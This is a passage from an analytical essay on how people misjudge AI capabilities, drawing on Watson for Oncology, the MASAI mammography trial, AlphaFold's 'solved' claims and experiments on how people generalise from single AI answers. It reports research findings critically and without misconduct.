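Much of what people wrongly believed about Watson for Oncology came from IBM's statements. As late as 2018, an executive said the system had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's patient histories and results. A hospital director who believed him was misinformed, which is different from knowing a computer's limits and overlooking them. Norden and the managers who saw his slides knew the limits, but they were selling the product rather than relying on its advice.

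Many doctors who used Watson relied on it very little. At Jupiter, it recommended a chemotherapy plan that the oncologists had already identified, and one of them said the accompanying articles made him more confident in the plan. According to Norden's slides, another doctor there told IBM that the hospital had bought the product "for marketing" and couldn't use it for most cases. A hospital in Copenhagen rejected Watson after its doctors agreed with it only about 33 per cent of the time. That may have been the right decision, since the doctors thought Watson gave too much weight to American studies, but they couldn't tell from the rate of agreement alone whose choices were better.

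Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, noticed that when a patient's cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson sometimes recommended a type of drug that he normally used only after it had. The study that Watson displayed in support was of patients whose cancer had spread. Kang caught the mismatch because he knew the field and read the evidence.

Other users found Watson harder to question. At Gil Medical Center, also in South Korea, patients met five doctors in a room where a screen showed Watson's advice with survival rates beside it. Uhn Lee, who ran the program, said that senior doctors would find it humiliating to keep arguing for another treatment against such evidence. He saw this as progress because junior doctors could now challenge senior ones. But the survival rates could make the advice seem to be based on survival data, when it actually reflected the preferences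 of doctors in New York.

The strongest evidence of reliance comes from UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson nearly 100 per cent of the time, according to Nan Chen, whose company owned most of the hospital. Nobody had measured how often Watson was right about Mongolian patients, and generalists with little training in cancer would have struggled to notice its mistakes. Following Watson may still have been their best option if it was right more often than they were. Without data on how the patients fared, the hospital could not tell whether its doctors relied on Watson too much. Interviews can't answer such questions either, and researchers have learned more from experiments in which they deliberately give doctors wrong advice.

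IBM told STAT in 2018 that 230 hospitals used Watson for Oncology and that it had released 11 updates in a year, adding national guidelines for several cancers. Memorial Sloan Kettering stressed that the treating doctor had to make the decision. IBM stopped offering the product at the end of 2020.

### A randomised trial of mammography

A Swedish trial called MASAI was a better test of a medical AI system, though for the much narrower job of finding breast cancer in screening mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Two radiologists normally read every scan in the Swedish program. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software in MASAI sent low-risk and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also gave the radiologists information to help them decide. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement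 or to the usual two readers, so they could attribute differences in the results to how the scans were read.

The radiologists who used the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests finding them early was useful.

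A higher detection rate can still mislead, because screening sometimes finds cancers that would never have caused harm. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026) that interval cancers were 12 per cent less common in the group with AI support. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could have been due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse.

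AI-supported screening detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without AI. Among women without cancer, 98.5 per cent correctly received a clear result in both groups. The trial has not shown that fewer women die, but it tested the software as radiologists would use it in practice and compared the results with what happened to the women. Studies of Watson for Oncology mostly compared its advice with what other doctors would have done.

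The MASAI trial studied an easier problem. A mammogram is a standard image, the question is whether it shows cancer, and much of the answer is known within about two years. A trial of Watson would have taken longer and needed to track side effects and survival, but IBM could have randomly assigned patients to doctors with and without it.

Even a program that does well in a test of the right task may not do as well at another hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google program on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The program detected more of the cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on new scans at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. These scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the program flagged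 a possible cancer.

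## AlphaFold and the statement that protein folding was solved

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. On 30 November 2020, the London company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict these shapes far more accurately than any earlier program. The evidence came from a blind test with definite right answers, a kind of test that Watson for Oncology never underwent. The test covered only part of what biologists mean by the protein folding problem, but some reports that day presented the problem as solved.

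### Three questions about folding

Christian Anfinsen shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on how a protein's sequence of amino acids determines its structure. Biologists have since divided the folding problem into three questions, which *Entropy-Enthalpy Compensations Fold Proteins in Precise Ways* lists:

- Structure: can a computer predict a protein's final shape from its sequence?
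- Path: how does the chain get into that shape so quickly?
- Forces: what physical code in the sequence makes the chain settle into that shape and not another?

One can answer the question about structure without answering the other two. Someone who had seen thousands of creased sheets of paper beside the finished origami figures could learn which pattern of creases makes a crane without knowing the order of the folds or why the paper holds its shape.

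The folding path also matters in medicine. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) point out in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* that diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's originate when the cell's machinery fails to ensure that proteins fold correctly.

### The CASP14 contest

DeepMind had entered the 14th round of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years since 1994. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers send teams the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have recently worked out, or are still working out, but have not released. Teams have three weeks to return predictions. The organisers choose difficult cases, so the proteins are on average harder to predict than a random selection of recently solved ones.

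AlphaFold 2 learned from a public database of more than 170,000 experimentally determined protein structures. For each new protein, it also uses the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across organisms, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often requires a matching change on the other. A neural network turns such clues into coordinates for the atoms and gives each part of the prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100.

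CASP's main measure of accuracy, GDT_TS, looks at one carbon atom in each amino acid, the alpha carbon. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains the calculation. The assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure, find the percentage of alpha carbons that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place, and average the four percentages. An ångström (Å) is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. Suppose that 60 per cent of the atoms are within 1 Å, 80 per cent within 2 Å, 95 per cent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. The score is then:

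(60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75

Outeiral and colleagues report that the average score in the category for proteins that resemble no known structure rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1 in 2020, and its median over all the contest's proteins was 92.4.

This was much stronger evidence than the Georgetown demonstration of 1954, because DeepMind did not choose the proteins. But GDT_TS does not measure the positions of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain and are responsible for much of a protein's chemistry. It also does not measure how the chain folded, so a program could score 100 without explaining the path the chain took or the forces that folded it.

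### How the statement widened

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), defined the protein folding problem as working out what shapes proteins fold into. By that definition, it was reasonable to call AlphaFold a solution. The press release, reproduced in *Developing an AI solution to 50-year-old protein challenge* (2020), was more exact. It credited AlphaFold with solving "protein structure prediction", which it said people often call the protein folding problem.

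John Moult, who co-founded CASP and chairs it, was less exact. In a statement quoted in Muoio's *DeepMind AI's protein folding prediction achieves unprecedented accuracy*, he said the field had been stuck for nearly 50 years on one problem, "how do proteins fold up?", and that DeepMind had produced a solution. Taken literally, that question is about the path a protein takes as it folds. He was more careful in another remark from late 2020, quoted in Nature's *After AlphaFold*, when he said that "in some sense, the problem is solved".

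The news reports used the stronger wording. MIT Technology Review ran the unqualified headline *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020), and Fortune (2020) reported that DeepMind had completed an almost 50-year-old quest. Both articles explained that the program predicts protein shapes, so a careful reader could tell what it had done.

Scientists also used the broad name "protein folding". Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped to assess the contest, called the relationship between sequence and structure "the protein folding problem" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). In January 2022, Abbas Ourmazd and two colleagues wrote that AlphaFold and a similar program, RoseTTAFold, had succeeded in "solving the 60-year-old problem of protein folding", according to the summary in BioXFEL's *Structural biology is solved*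 (2022).

This case differs from Simon's forecasts and the hopes for Watson, because few of these people inferred that AlphaFold could do something it had not yet done. People were already calling structure prediction "protein folding" before AlphaFold existed, a name that Outeiral and colleagues consider a misnomer. Readers could therefore mistake a true statement about structure for a statement about the whole problem. Specialists knew what the contest had measured, but a reader outside the field who saw the word "solved" had little reason to suspect that two questions remained.

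Ourmazd and his colleagues came closest to the acceptance step. In a passage Helliwell quotes in *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*, they wondered whether scientists could "in good conscience" go on asking students to spend months or years determining protein structures. Those experiments are how scientists would discover that a prediction is wrong. But the same article acknowledged that the programs could not predict a protein's function and mechanism from its sequence, and proposed that as the next goal.

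### The letter in *Science*

Researchers objected almost at once. Folding@home, a project that simulates moving proteins on volunteers' computers, published *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold's advance*. It called AlphaFold a tremendous advance in predicting a protein's dominant structure, but said that how proteins reach that structure was still unknown.

The best-known objection is a letter that four structural biologists published in *Science* in February 2022, after an editorial there had described the protein-folding problem as solved. Helliwell, a crystallographer, quotes its main points. The biologists estimated that even AlphaFold's best predictions were only about as accurate as experimental structures with a resolution of 4 Å. Resolution is roughly the size of the smallest detail an experiment can show, and 4 Å is too coarse for most questions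 about how a drug fits a protein. They added that a single sequence can take several shapes. To them, solving the problem meant predicting structures from the underlying physics and chemistry.

Helliwell tested the point about accuracy on an enzyme from sheep liver that he had studied for his doctorate in the 1970s. He took AlphaFold's prediction for the human version of the enzyme and adjusted it to fit 2 Å X-ray data from the sheep enzyme. The fit was as good as crystallographers normally expect. The adjusted model also revealed the position of a sulfate ion, which AlphaFold had not predicted. He concluded that such a prediction would have saved him about a year.

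Helliwell's result contradicts the letter less than it seems to. The four biologists were describing an uncorrected prediction, whereas Helliwell corrected his with experimental data before he judged it. He showed that AlphaFold can give an experimenter a very good starting point, at least for one enzyme.

The point that a protein can take several shapes is harder to answer, and Helliwell agreed with it. Lane argues in *Protein structure prediction has reached the single-structure frontier* that AlphaFold 2 and its rivals are limited by returning one structure when a real protein moves among many.

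Whether a solution to protein folding has to start from physics depends on what someone wants from it. A chemist who needs a protein's shape can use a correct one from any source. But someone who wants to know why the protein takes that shape learns little from a program that has found patterns in other proteins' shapes.

### Tests of folding paths

Outeiral and colleagues tested whether programs that predict a protein's structure also reproduce the path it takes as it folds. These programs improve a structure step by step, so the researchers altered seven of them to print the intermediate stages, and DeepMind supplied the stages from AlphaFold 2. The researchers then compared the results with laboratory data on 170 proteins.

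In the first test, the programs had to classify each protein by whether it folds in a single step or pauses at an intermediate shape. Random guessing would be right half the time. AlphaFold 2 was right about 61 per cent of the time, averaged over the two classes, and RoseTTAFold did about as well. A simple formula that used only the length of the protein chain reached 66 per cent.

The researchers also looked at folding speed in 79 proteins. Again, chain length predicted it better than any of the seven programs did, and they thought AlphaFold 2 was unlikely to do better than chain length. For 11 proteins, they had data on which parts take shape first. Of the five programs they scored on this, only EVfold did better than chance, and RoseTTAFold did worse than chance. Between 30 and 40 per cent of AlphaFold's intermediate structures had atoms placed where they would collide.

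The test is strong evidence that "solved" does not apply to the question of what path a protein takes as it folds. It does not refute any claim by DeepMind, which had not presented these stages as a simulation of folding. It also does not prove that the network has learned no physics, because a program could use correct physics and still reach the final shape by an unnatural route. Outeiral and colleagues cautioned that the laboratory categories are imprecise and that a protein may fold differently at another temperature or acidity.

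### Predictions against experimental maps

Researchers also disputed how accurate the details of AlphaFold's predicted structures were. Crystallographers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and calculate a map of its electron density. They fit a model of the atoms into this map and deposit the model in the public database. Most evaluations compare a prediction with the deposited model, but a mismatch could come from an error in the deposited model. Some researchers had therefore argued that AlphaFold might be more accurate than the deposited models.

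Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, using 102 good maps that they had calculated without the deposited models. They had used AlphaFold's predictions to calculate the maps, so any bias should have favored AlphaFold. The deposited models still fitted much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 between model and map, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Part of the gap came from predictions that were slightly bent or stretched as a whole, but correcting this raised their average correlation only to 0.67.

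A protein's shape varies a little from one crystal to another, so some disagreement is normal. To allow for this, Terwilliger and colleagues also compared pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. The table gives the errors in the positions of alpha carbons.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
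| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Among side chains that AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence, 20 per cent differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7 per cent clearly conflicted with the map. The true error rate is probably between these figures. For the same protein in two crystals, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent. Errors were just as common in the parts biologists cared about. AlphaFold had the side chain clearly wrong in 53 (7 per cent) of 733 amino acids that the original publications mentioned by name.

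These were favorable cases. AlphaFold's confidence score was above 90 for 86 per cent of the amino acids in the study, but it is that high for only 36 per cent of those in human proteins. Many of the rest are in stretches that have no fixed shape to predict.

The confidence scores are very useful for seeing where to be careful, although one in ten of the most confident positions was still off by more than 2 Å. DeepMind had itself published similar error estimates. A scientist who took a prediction for an experimental result would therefore be ignoring a warning supplied with it, as people are claimed to do. Terwilliger and colleagues recommended treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking important details by experiment.

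### The part that biologists needed

Other scientists thought the word "solved" was right as long as it referred to structure. Agard, Bowman and colleagues wrote in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last* (2022) that the predictions were becoming "the requisite starting point for many protein scientists". Most protein scientists want to know what their protein looks like so that they can study what it does, which they can do without knowing how it folded. When Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the citation was for protein structure prediction, not folding.

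There is good evidence that the predictions were useful. An X-ray experiment loses some of the information needed to determine a protein's structure, and crystallographers often recover it by starting from a known, similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which every known structure had failed as a starting point and AlphaFold's prediction worked. Both main crystallography software packages now import its predictions.

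A crystallographer who starts from a bad prediction will usually find that it does not fit the experimental data, which protects against overreliance. A biologist who only looks at the predicted shape has no such check. Someone designing a drug needs the details that AlphaFold 2 gets wrong most often or leaves out, such as side chains and the small molecules that bind to a protein.

Newer programs have partly filled these gaps. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts proteins together with DNA, small molecules and ions. But the wider folding problem is still open. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, a 2025 review, treats structure prediction as one of three parts of the problem, alongside the physical code and the mechanism. *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*, a review from January 2026, attributes the slow progress partly to missing data.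 Databases contain predicted final structures for more than 214 million proteins but lack experimental structures for the intermediate shapes, so programs that learn from examples have little to learn from. The review cites the test of 170 proteins as evidence of how existing programs handle these shapes, and its title calls for a new generation of methods.

### Illusions of understanding

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, have a more general worry about AI in research. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they argue that scientists who trust AI tools may come to believe they understand more about the world than they do. People often mistake other people's knowledge for their own. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood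 it better themselves, though they had been told nothing about how it worked. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to make the same mistake with AI, and think that heavy workloads and the wish to be objective make researchers especially likely to trust it. They describe three illusions.

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. Scientists have this illusion when they treat a predictive model as an explanation of what it predicts. This mistake is easy to make with AlphaFold because its predictions are excellent, but its intermediate stages reveal almost nothing about how proteins fold. The structural biologists who wrote about AlphaFold mostly distinguished prediction from explanation, including some who had called the problem solved. Their writing is weak evidence about everyone else, since biologists under the illusion would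 have no reason to write a letter to *Science* about the distinction. A better test would be to have biologists rate their understanding of folding and then explain it, and to check whether those who use AlphaFold overestimate their understanding more than those who don't.

Scientists have the illusion of exploratory breadth if they think they are considering every testable hypothesis but are considering only those that AI tools can test. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that science as a whole had narrowed in the way Messeri and Crockett feared. But scientists have the illusion only if they fail to notice the narrowing. In structural biology, AlphaFold's success led several researchers to call for work on what it could not do, such as predicting mechanisms and the behavior of proteins without a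 fixed shape.

The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers. Messeri and Crockett mainly mean social and disciplinary points of view, which matter more when a program judges research proposals or stands in for human participants than when it predicts the position of an atom. AlphaFold's training data do bias it towards the shapes that proteins take in experiments such as crystallography. Some researchers came close to this illusion when they suggested that AlphaFold's predictions might be more accurate than the deposited models, but they had a sensible argument, and Terwilliger and colleagues were able to test the suggestion and show that it was wrong.

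Messeri and Crockett do not oppose the use of AI in science. They consider the risk low when researchers use it for work they could do themselves, and they acknowledge that the tension between prediction and explanation is much older than AI. They also maintain that better AI cannot cure the illusions, because they come from how people extend trust. This seems too strong for AlphaFold, since a program that correctly predicted folding paths would give biologists part of what some believe they already have.

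A more basic problem is that the argument rests largely on experiments with the general public and on scientists' writing about their hopes for AI. Scientists who use a tool without understanding it are under an illusion only if they misjudge what they know. All scientists depend on instruments and colleagues whose work they could not reproduce.

### A survey of scientists

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, write that debates about such risks have had little empirical evidence to draw on. Their report, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, includes a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

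Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent of all respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and collecting data. If these scientists were accepting AI's suggestions as finished results, they would have no reason to queue them for testing. Of those who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter.

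The survey has weaknesses as evidence about overreliance. Scientists described their own habits, and the time they spent checking does not measure how many errors they caught. Hall notes that the researchers recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Most of the report's authors work for a company that sells AI. The researchers did not assess the hypotheses in the backlog. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many seemed worth considering, but a longer list does not help if most of it is wrong.

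Gamble reports that most respondents thought AI was broadening research agendas and making them more ambitious, yet about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Scientists who believe their field is widening while they themselves choose safer questions may be under the illusion of exploratory breadth that Messeri and Crockett described. But the respondents who reported this effect on their own work are aware of it and can resist it.

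How long it takes to test a hypothesis depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system to find out whether it works.

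## Experiments on how people generalise from one AI success to other tasks

The historical record seldom shows whether an executive or a newspaper reader overestimated a computer because of a demonstration, an advertisement, wishful thinking or ignorance. In an experiment, researchers can show people one success or one failure, keep everything else the same, and ask what they now expect of the machine on another task. Several groups have done this with language models, which suit the purpose because one program will attempt chemistry, arithmetic and parenting advice, and its users have to guess which of them it does well.

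### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, described this guessing formally. The human generalization function describes how a person revises their beliefs about a model f after seeing its response to a question x′. Its output, b(x | x′, f), is the person's estimate of the probability that the model will answer a different question x correctly. Someone who has watched a model solve a college physics problem may raise their estimate for elementary arithmetic and leave their estimate for Japanese literature unchanged.

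People's beliefs about a model affect how well it does in practice, because people decide which questions to give it. Testers usually score a model by the share of a fixed set of questions it answers correctly. In everyday use, the mix of questions depends on what people believe about the model. A model that correctly answers every question its rival can, and more besides, never scores lower than the rival on a fixed set, but it can score lower in everyday use if people give it more of the questions it gets wrong.

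Vafa and colleagues give an example in which one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable calculus. Suppose each topic has 100 questions.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 correct | 100 correct |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 correct | 0 correct |
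| Multivariable calculus | 0 correct | 100 correct |
| Score on all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| What the user trusts it with | Arithmetic | All three topics |
| Score in use | 100% | 67% |

The user of the first model soon learns that it can only do arithmetic and uses it for nothing else. The user of the second sees it solve advanced calculus problems and assumes it can solve easier ones too, as people would assume of a student.

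Users are not always worse off with a model that scores lower in use. The second model gives 200 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, while the first gives 100 correct answers and none wrong. If a correct answer does 1 unit of good and a wrong answer does c units of harm, the second model is worth 200 − 100c and the first is worth 100. So the second model, though better, is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good. That is unlikely for a student who can look up the solutions, but quite likely for an engineer who can't.

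Vafa and colleagues also proved that a weaker model can score higher in use than a stronger one. If one model can answer everything another can, and neither gets every question right or every question wrong, there is always some way of choosing questions that gives the weaker model the higher score. How common this is depends on how people actually generalise, which the researchers went on to measure.

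### What people inferred from a single answer

One survey used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as law, literature and mathematics, and included puzzles meant to be hard for language models. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements.

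In a pilot study that paired questions at random, most judgements did not change. To find pairs that did change people's minds, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the answers they had so far and used it to select most of the pairs for the next stage. After seven stages, they tested it on 492 new pairs. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT picked out the first about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a formula that used only whether the earlier answer was correct and 50 per cent for guessing. People's generalisations are therefore fairly predictable from the wording of the two questions.

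The researchers then had BERT predict people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs. The average predicted probability that a belief would change was 0.46 if the model had answered the first question wrongly and 0.32 if it had answered correctly. These figures measure how often people would revise a belief, not by how much. Still, they fit poorly with the idea that people are swayed mainly by success, and are closer to algorithm aversion.

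A correct answer about a television sitcom barely changed people's beliefs about whether a model could do arithmetic. A correct answer to a simple question about color did little to raise their confidence in the model's chemistry, but a wrong answer lowered it, presumably because people expect a model that fails an easy question to fail harder ones.

If one success convinced people that a computer could solve everything, their estimates should have gone up for most other questions, but they did not. A single answer therefore rarely made people much more trusting. This does not show that they trusted the model little to begin with, because someone who already believes that a model can answer nearly anything has little room to become more confident.

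When people did generalise from a success, they were sometimes badly wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics question became more confident that a basic arithmetic sum would be answered correctly, but the model Llama-2 got it wrong. Llama-2 also gave the players' positions correctly in one puzzle about a soccer team but not in a nearly identical one. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong, when one was about a stabbing and the other about a parent taking away a child's games.

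### When a more capable model does worse

To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched what each model could do. Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the person's belief that it will. The score for one question is:

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Confidence in a correct answer raises the score, and so does doubt about a wrong one, which counts α times as much. A person who applies these weights should use the model whenever b, their confidence that it will answer correctly, is at least α × (1 − b), or equivalently at least α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99. The researchers divided each total by the highest possible total, so that a perfect match would score 1. The results for four of the eight models follow.

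| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, ranked first at the 50 and 90 per cent thresholds but last at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and so perform worse when mistakes have serious consequences.

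The figures only weakly support that. At the 99 per cent threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers estimated these scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may account for some of the difference. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on wrong answers. A score of 0.38 therefore means roughly that, when a model was about to get a question wrong, people on average gave it a little over a 60 per cent chance of getting it right. This was true of all eight models. Because 60 per cent is far below 99 per cent, a user who insisted on 99 per cent confidence would have avoided many of these errors.

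The beliefs in this comparison were BERT's predictions of what participants would believe, each based on a single earlier answer. The models are also years out of date. The result is best read as showing that people were poor at predicting errors, whichever model made them.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion using a mathematical model. In the model, a worker divides a limited amount of effort among projects, and an AI system helps with each. If the worker knows how good the system is, a better system always raises total output, because the worker can safely spend less effort on each project and take on more. A worker who overrates the system cuts effort too much, and over some range of AI capability, improving the system therefore lowers total output. If the worker underrates the system, improving it still raises output, but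 more slowly. Qi and Wang ran no experiment, so we don't know how often real workers fall within the harmful range.

### Expecting one general ability

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) followed people's beliefs for longer. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the workers then learned both actual scores. The researchers matched the partners so that the AI did about as well as the human in each topic.

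People who never learned the scores thought, on average, that an AI partner had beaten them by 3.0 points out of 12 and a human partner by 0.8. They had not seen the AI succeed at anything in the experiment. People who got feedback adjusted their estimates over the first four to six sets and changed them little after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated a good AI partner about 0.6 points above an equally good human.

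Kelly and colleagues tested whether people thought of their partner as having one ability or several. They adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing in which a score is modelled as a person's ability minus the difficulty of the questions, plus some noise. The partner had a single ability in one version of their model and a separate ability for each topic in another. They fitted both versions to the first 12 estimates of each worker who received feedback, then used them to predict the last four. The version with separate abilities predicted better, assigning about 10 per cent more probability to the estimates people actually made about an AI, so people had noticed that their AI partner was better at some topics than others.

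Even so, people expected an AI partner's abilities to be much more closely related than a human partner's. This was clearest when weak AI partners did worse than people expected in the first round. People then lowered their estimates in all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating the AI. By the last round, their estimates for the different topics were still too close together, because their overall opinion of the AI had made them too low for its stronger topics and kept them too high for its weaker ones.

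The same habit can therefore produce overreliance and underreliance at once. It is also closer to what the claim describes than anything in the survey of single answers, because an opinion formed on one topic spread to unrelated ones. But the opinion that spread here was unfavourable, and all the workers were judging trivia, a narrow activity in which someone might reasonably expect an AI's accuracy to be similar across subjects.

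### Judging AI by what people find hard

Teachers assume that a student who solves a hard problem can solve an easy one. AI systems, however, often have jagged capabilities, meaning that their strengths and weaknesses do not match what humans find hard or easy. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people still reason about AI as they would about a student, a habit they call human projection.

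An example shows why the reasoning works for students. Suppose that a strong student solves 95 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80 per cent and 10 per cent. The strong student is six times as likely as the weak one to solve a hard problem, but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one. The weak student is four times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but only 2.25 times as likely to fail a hard one. Successes on hard problems and failures on easy ones are therefore the best evidence of a student's ability. The same is true of a machine, provided that the same problems are hard for the machine.

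Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The adults answered 67 per cent of the problems correctly on average, and ChatGPT 82 per cent. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, from those that nearly everyone could solve to those that hardly anyone could.

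The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers. On average, people gave it an 80 per cent chance of being correct, which was almost exactly right, but their estimates were too high for some problems and too low for others. They gave it about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest. A separate group of 222 people predicted another human's answers, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty. Much of that difference seems to come from a belief that computers are good at mathematics. The tenth of the second group who were most optimistic about the person they were judging gave estimates that looked nearly the same as those for ChatGPT, so people apparently pictured ChatGPT as a person with a gift for mathematics.

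Participants next saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem, and revised their estimate for another. A success raised the estimate more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy for them. According to the researchers' regression, a success on a problem that 80% of people failed would have raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one that nobody failed. This is good evidence that people extrapolate from impressive successes, since ChatGPT's score did not depend on how hard people found the problems. But both problems were in mathematics, and the one participants made estimates for was always among the hardest, so a success on another hard problem may also have seemed more relevant.

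In a further experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested how people choose between a human and an AI. They selected easy problems that humans solved 78 per cent of the time and hard problems that humans solved 23 per cent of the time. The AI solved both types 66 per cent of the time. Each of 117 participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI, learning after each whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose one or the other for ten more problems of each type. The best plan was to give the AI the hard problems and a human the easy ones, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 from giving the AI everything.

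For half of the participants, the AI was presented as a chatbot, with a name and typed answers. In that group, 34 per cent gave it every task and 55 per cent chose the best plan. The other half saw the same AI presented as a plain "black box". Only 15 per cent of them gave it every task, and 73 per cent chose the best plan. About a third of the chatbot group therefore assumed that an AI that succeeded on hard problems would also succeed on easy ones, even after they had watched it work and could have seen it fail. Presenting the AI as a black box made this mistake less common.

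Human projection can also make people trust a machine too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents equally unhelpful answers that a parenting chatbot called Dewey had actually given. Some were understandable misreadings of the question, and others were mistakes that no person would make. Afterwards, 49 per cent of the parents who saw understandable misreadings asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the stranger mistakes. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so a few strange mistakes had put some parents off a good source of advice.

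People project their own choices onto AI, as well as their sense of what is difficult. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had people make choices about money, such as how much risk to take, and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. On every problem, the average prediction was closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to predict that it would choose as they had. People with more experience of such systems predicted no better, which suggests that using them is not enough to correct the error.

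### Errors on easy tasks

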